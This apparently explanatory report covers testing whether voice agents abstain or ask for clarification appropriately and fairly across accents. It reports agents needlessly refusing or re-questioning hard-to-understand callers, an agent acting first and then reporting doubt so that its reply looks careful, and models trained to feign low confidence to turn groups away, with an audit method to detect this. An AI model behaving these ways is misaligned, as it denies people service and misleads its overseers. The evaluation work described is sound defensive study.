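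A developer who looked only at the invented answers would have called this a success. In a voice agent, callers with unfamiliar voices could get most of the needless refusals and have to spell their names on every call, even though the agent had understood them.

### Pairs that separate the voice from the content

A developer can remove the shortcut by making sure that the voice alone doesn't predict the right behaviour. Each speaker contributes two versions of a request, one with a clear postcode and one with noise covering part of it.

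| Speaker | Clear postcode | Part of the postcode hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar voice | Act | Ask for the postcode |
| Unfamiliar voice | Act | Ask for the postcode |

A model that questions every unfamiliar voice is now right only half the time for those speakers. If the developer gives credit only when the model handles both versions of a pair correctly, it gets no credit for them. A model that never asks gets no credit either. This standard is hard to meet. Latif and colleagues cite a test of text agents in which the best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs.

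If only the unclear version in each pair contains added noise, the model can learn to ask whenever it detects noise. Some clear versions should therefore have noise over unimportant words, and some unclear versions should have no noise but still be ambiguous, such as when the caller's "thirteenth" could be "thirtieth". The developer can also reward the model for naming the missing detail, as *Abstain-R1* does, because a model that reacts only to the voice can't identify which detail to ask about.

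In the training labels, "clear" has to mean that the agent's recogniser gets the words right. If a caller says "pen" distinctly and the recogniser writes "pin", a person would call the recording clear, but the agent would be wrong to act on the transcript. The best remedy is to train the recogniser on that pronunciation. Until it improves, the agent should learn to confirm the word in another way. The developer also has to recheck the labels after each update to the recogniser, because the new version may correctly transcribe a recording that the old one got wrong.

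Real speakers are preferable to synthetic voices for making training pairs. Nesterenko and colleagues asked the same 214 questions about passages read by a synthetic voice and by people. One system they tested transcribed the passage with Whisper and answered with a text model. When told to abstain if necessary, it made up answers to 11.1% of the unanswerable questions with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with human readers. The difference came from transcription, since Qwen2-Audio's results hardly depended on the voice. An agent trained only on pairs with synthetic voices could therefore learn when to abstain from speech that is much easier to transcribe than its callers'.

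### Training, prompting or a separate component

Prompting is the easiest option, but it mostly changes how often a model abstains rather than how well it chooses when to. The prompts that made robots more cautious had the same weakness. In the RLCR experiments, asking a model to analyse its doubts reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR training reduced it to 0.09 even without such an analysis. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three vision-language models to ask for clarification when uncertain, but the models often struggled to turn uncertainty into a suitable question.

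A separate model that estimates confidence does better. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, its calibration error was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on others, nearly as good as RLCR's. The drawback is the expense of training and running two large models.

Nesterenko and colleagues trained a small component to read Qwen2-Audio's internal signals before it answers and predict which unanswerable questions it would answer anyway. Given one question that the model would answer and one that it wouldn't, the predictor ranked them correctly about 77% of the time. Comparing ten answers to the same question did no better than chance, because on 92% of the unanswerable questions the model either answered all ten times or abstained all ten times. The 77% figure is imprecise because one of the two classes had only 25 questions, and it is the best result from 16 versions.

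This predictor may not help much with mishearing. Its useful signals came from the end of the prompt and the text of the question, and signals from the recording alone predicted almost nothing. It seems to detect unanswerable questions rather than misheard words.

The decision layer built by Latif and colleagues has a similar limit, because it depends on the signals it receives. If the recogniser wrongly outputs "pin" with a confidence of 0.95, the layer will probably let the action through. Only better perception, calibrated confidence scores or a record of measured errors can prevent that, and the first two require training.

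Older telephone systems used the recogniser's confidence to decide whether to accept, confirm or reject a request, but Latif and colleagues say current audio agents have largely abandoned this practice. A developer could restore it by training the recogniser and its confidence estimates on the people it serves worst, and setting the thresholds in ordinary software outside the model. That software can also consider which receptionist is free and how well they understand the caller, as learning to defer requires. If callers complain that the agent questions them too often, the operator can change the threshold the same day without retraining.

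## How can anyone check that it limits itself correctly?

An agent limits itself correctly if it acts when it has understood the person, does something else when it hasn't, and gets the person what they needed either way. A test has to measure all three for each group of people, because an agent can do well on one by doing badly on another. For example, it can avoid mistakes by turning away everyone who is hard to understand.

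The operator of a telephone agent could start by recruiting volunteers who state their own accent or disability. They would all make the same requests over the same kinds of phone line, and the operator would log what the agent heard, how confident it was and what it did.

### A curve for each group

The operator ranks each group's calls by the agent's confidence, then works out the agent's accuracy on the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Plotting these figures gives a curve of selective accuracy against coverage. The log has to include the agent's best guess on calls where it abstained, or the curve will stop at the current threshold.

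The next table gives three points on each curve for the telephone agent that declined callers below a confidence threshold. The strict setting is a new invented example.

| Threshold | Familiar accent: coverage | Selective accuracy | Unfamiliar accent: coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Current | 80% | 96% | 40% | 68% |
| Strict | 50% | 98% | 15% | 67% |

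The curve rises for the familiar accent and falls slightly for the unfamiliar one. None of these thresholds makes the agent reliable for callers with the unfamiliar accent, so the operator has to improve the recogniser or offer those callers another channel.

The plot should also mark where the current threshold puts each group. Someone who compared the two groups only at 40% coverage would miss that, at that threshold, the agent serves twice as many callers with the familiar accent. The agent can't give both groups equal coverage and equal selective accuracy while it hears one of them so much worse, so the test plan should state in advance whether the gap in coverage or the gap in selective accuracy matters more.

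### What happened to each caller

The curves cover only the agent's decision to act or abstain, so the operator also needs to record what happened next. Any one of these figures can mislead on its own.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Selective accuracy | It rises if the agent serves only the easiest callers |
| Coverage | It rises if the agent guesses |
| Questions asked | The number is low if the agent doesn't notice its errors |
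| Channel switches | A text link counts even if the caller has no smartphone |
| Handovers | A transfer counts even if the caller hangs up in the queue |
| Refusals | There are none if the agent keeps asking until the caller gives up |
| Tasks finished | The figure leaves out the caller's effort and any mistakes along the way |

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition of success. In its example, a user asks an agent to send a package to 15 Oak Street. The tester runs the task once with the original recording and once with a copy in which silence replaces "fifteen". To succeed, the agent has to place the right order without doing anything forbidden along the way. If it sends the package to number 50, then cancels and reorders after a correction, it fails even though it reached the goal. It also fails if it guesses the missing number,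 even correctly.

The tester also counts the user's extra turns and keeps abandoned calls in the results. Ivry and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real agents, and it needs two changes to test for person-dependent error. First, the user's replies have to be hard to understand too. The method adds no noise to them, but someone with slurred speech answers the agent's question in the same voice the agent misheard. Second, the method has to compare different speakers making the same request, because there is no "clean copy" of an accent.

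Some failures are too serious for good average performance to offset. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes that clinicians define critical failures in advance, and that such a failure can block deployment even if average performance is good. One hypothetical example is an agent that checks on Somali-speaking patients after surgery and misses a warning sign. The proposal is untested, but the principle suits a system whose worst errors may all fall on a small group.

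### Pairs that constant caution cannot pass

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents abstain when they should. They wrote 263 pairs of nearly identical typed tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. For example, an agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document. In the task where it should stop, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

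An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets at most half the individual tasks right and passes no pairs. If an agent acts at random with probability *p*, its chance of passing a pair is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

For tasks that change something, such as a booking, software checks whether the agent made the change, and a language model judges whether its final reply was a refusal or a question. The agent passes only if both checks give the right result. This catches agents that act first and express doubt afterwards. In one example, an agent cancels a flight, then notices that the rebooking instructions contradict each other and reports the problem, so anyone who read only its reply would think it had been careful.

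The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at completing tasks. Each model attempted each task once, which gives the top score a margin of error of about six points. Newer models may do better.

### A proposal for testing people

Liu and colleagues used typed requests, so their results don't show how agents handle speech they perceive badly. The extension described here is only a proposal.

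The pairs described for training could also serve as a test. In each pair, a speaker makes the same request twice, once with a clear postcode and once with a partly hidden one. Each test set would combine a pair from someone with a familiar accent and a pair from someone with an unfamiliar one. The agent would get credit only if it handled all four calls correctly, so an agent acting at random would pass at most 1 set in 16.

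If the recogniser mishears the clear postcode, asking is right in both of that speaker's calls, and an agent that questions speakers with that accent every time would appear to have judged well. The operator should exclude such sets from this score and report how many there were for each group, since they measure perception itself.

The test needs speakers whose recordings the developer did not use in training. The operator should also vary the layout of the agent's instructions, because some models' caution disappeared when researchers changed the order of the answer options.

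### How EVA-Bench scores clarification

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents with simulated callers who wanted help with flights, human resources or computer problems. A language model rated each conversation from 1 to 3 on five kinds of failure, including going ahead on ambiguous input. The lowest rating is the conversation's score, which must be at least 2 to pass this part of the test.

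Under the rules, an agent has to settle any ambiguity before it changes a record or does something irreversible. It can do a simple lookup without asking first, but it has to ask if the lookup fails. The standard is higher for agents that process sound directly, because they should expect to mishear letters, numbers and names.

The rating also depends on the warning signs the agent had. An agent that saves a name without reading it back normally gets a 2 if the name matches the transcript. But if the caller has already rejected a read-back, or the transcript contains two versions of the same code, the agent has to resolve the problem before saving anything. If it doesn't, it rightly gets a 1, even if the saved value matches the latest one in the transcript, because a lucky guess doesn't show good judgement.

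The rule still misses many errors that depend on the person. If an agent uses a separate speech recogniser, the rating uses the transcript that the agent's language model received. If the recogniser turns a caller's surname into the same wrong name every time, the transcript shows no sign of doubt, so the agent loses no marks for failing to ask. A separate check of the final database catches the mistake, though.

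EVA-Bench also rates how efficiently the conversation moves forward, but it doesn't penalise an agent for repeating a question after an obvious mishearing. Although that is fair to the agent, the rating doesn't show the burden on a caller who has to give the same code five times. An operator who uses EVA-Bench therefore needs to count questions separately for each group.

When the simulated callers had a French accent, the task completion rate of agents with a separate speech recogniser fell by 10 percentage points on average, and by 17 points for the worst agent. The three agents that convert speech directly to speech showed no significant loss of accuracy. Only one French-accented voice was tested, so some of the effect may come from that voice rather than the accent. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that τ-Voice changed callers' personas along with their accents, so its accent effect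 may partly reflect how the callers behaved.

Results varied widely across repeated runs. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 met the accuracy standard in 47% of runs. It passed at least one of five runs in 71% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five was 28%. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the system will work for a caller every time.

### How many callers a test needs

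Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks for one group and 85% for another. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, the number of independent calls needed from each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025 ≈ 680.

The outcomes of one speaker's calls are correlated, because an agent that mishears someone once will probably mishear them again. If each speaker makes *m* calls and this correlation is ρ, the operator has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The next table assumes ρ = 0.3.

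| Calls per speaker | Speakers needed per group | Total calls per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 680 | 680 |
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 210 | 10,700 |

Extra calls from the same people soon stop helping, because at this correlation the test needs about 205 speakers per group however often each one calls. A single surgery could hardly recruit 205 people with impaired speech after a stroke, so the supplier or a national body would have to run the test for many surgeries at once.

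Measuring selective accuracy requires a larger sample because it includes only the calls where the agent acted. If the agent acts on 40% of a group's calls, it takes 1,700 calls to get 680 useful cases, even if every call comes from a different person.

Large gaps are much easier to detect. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time for one group and 55% for the other, about 22 independent calls per group are enough. A small test can therefore reveal a severe problem, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that the agent serves both groups equally well. Rare dangerous errors are also easy to miss. Even if 300 independent calls contain no wrong medicine orders, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

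### Simulated callers

Because volunteers are expensive, many developers have a language model play the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this works by asking people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to use a customer-service agent based on GPT-4o. Each person typed requests for four of 18 retail tasks.

The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, but only 22 people in that age group spoke African American English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

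Because everyone typed, mishearing can't explain the gap. A voice agent could have the same problem with dialect, plus speech recognition errors. GPT-4o is an old model, so the percentages don't describe current agents.

The researchers also measured how closely simulated users matched real ones. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. If *sᵢ* is that success rate at level *i*, *hᵢ* the rate with real people and *wᵢ* the share of real attempts at that level, the mismatch is

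Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|.

It was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. So the simulation was least informative about speakers of African American English, the group the agent served worst.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They put a task in the hardest level if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. Real users would then seem to do surprisingly well on those tasks. Both groups drew on the same tasks, so the sorting is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them.

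The choice of simulator also affected the results. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the dialects. Simulated callers are a cheap way to find faults, but before claiming that an agent works for a particular group, an operator should test it with people from that group.

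### When fairness metrics disagree

Research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition (Sanon, 2026, *Certifying fairness in face recognition*). Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* describes a comparison of 19 metrics and concludes that the right one depends on the type of bias.

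Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) had already found two proposed fairness measures hard to interpret when they applied them to 126 algorithms in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*.

An invented example shows how two reasonable metrics can disagree.

| System | False matches per million, group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
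| Y | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 |

System Y looks fairer than system X by the ratio but not by the difference. For someone in group B, X is the better choice, because Y is 200 times as likely to match them falsely. Metrics that compare only the best-served and worst-served groups also ignore everyone in between.

According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 calls for testers to report differences and ratios in error rates for each group but doesn't prescribe a single fairness score. The same approach makes sense for voice agents. Before the test, an operator can choose the main metric based on which error does the most harm, and afterward it can publish the full results for every group. Otherwise it could calculate all 19 metrics after the test and advertise the most flattering one.

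### Feigned doubt

An operator could also abuse abstention. For example, a lender that doesn't want customers from a certain district could have its model report low confidence in its judgments of their applications, then turn them away as "uncertain". The model would still judge those applications accurately, and the refusals would look like caution.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser et al., 2025) showed that a developer can train a model to behave this way while keeping it accurate overall. The paper also proposed detecting the feigned doubt by checking whether the model is underconfident, meaning that it is right far more often than its stated confidence implies.

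Suppose an auditor has 200 recordings from the affected group, with known answers, and the model states a confidence of 0.55 for each. If the model is right on 110, or 55%, its low confidence is justified. If it is right on 190, or 95%, the auditor needs to explain the 40-point gap.

The operator may not want to reveal its model, and could show the auditor a different one from the one it uses on customers. The method deals with both problems through cryptography:

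1. The operator commits to its model by publishing a kind of sealed fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the model but prevents the operator from swapping it unnoticed.
2. The auditor supplies reference data with known answers.
3. The operator runs the committed model on the data and produces a zero-knowledge proof. This lets the auditor verify the calibration result without seeing the model's internal values.
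4. When the model later serves a customer, the operator can prove that the stated confidence came from the same model.

The check works only if the reference data includes the people the operator is trying to avoid. An auditor with no recordings of stroke survivors can't discover that a model's reported doubt about them is false. Underconfidence can also be a mistake, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy justifies investigation but doesn't prove intent.

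A calibration check also misses other ways of turning people away. An operator could leave its recogniser bad at understanding one group, and its low confidence for that group would then be accurate. Comparing error rates between groups would reveal this. The operator could also set a stricter confidence threshold for one group in separate software, which a proof about the model wouldn't cover. An auditor can find such a rule by comparing refusal rates for callers from different groups whose transcripts had the same confidence.

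### Checks after launch

Real callers may differ from the volunteers, so an operator has to keep checking once the agent is in use. Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they don't show how common a problem is. People need a way to complain that doesn't go through the agent.

The operator can learn more from abandoned calls by looking at what the caller did next. Someone who hangs up and never rings back may have found the answer or gone without care. Someone who hangs up three times in a week and then visits the surgery has almost certainly had trouble. The operator can count callers with several failed calls in a row without guessing anyone's accent or disability, although the count will be less accurate when people share a phone. Follow-up calls to a sample of people who hung up would help explain the rest.

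To find wrong requests that the agent submitted with confidence, someone has to listen, with the callers' permission, to a random sample of calls that the system recorded as successful and compare the audio with what the agent wrote. Complaints and hang-ups won't reveal these errors, and checking only the low-confidence calls would miss them because the agent didn't notice anything wrong.

The operator should repeat the group tests before each update to the recogniser, the language model or the thresholds. If a supplier can change a hosted model without notice, the contract should require a warning and let the operator keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

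Running both versions on the same recordings makes a change easier to detect. Suppose the operator has one recording from each of 700 people with an unfamiliar accent. The new version correctly transcribes 20 that the old one got wrong but gets 55 wrong that the old one got right. The net loss is 35 recordings, or five percentage points. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. Average accuracy for all callers might still have risen, so the operator should decide in advance how large a loss for any group will block an update.

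Saved recordings can't test a whole conversation, because a new version may ask different questions and the recorded caller can't answer them. A few volunteers from each group should call the new version before it goes live. The operator also needs to add new recordings over time and withhold some from the developer, who could otherwise tune the agent to the test.
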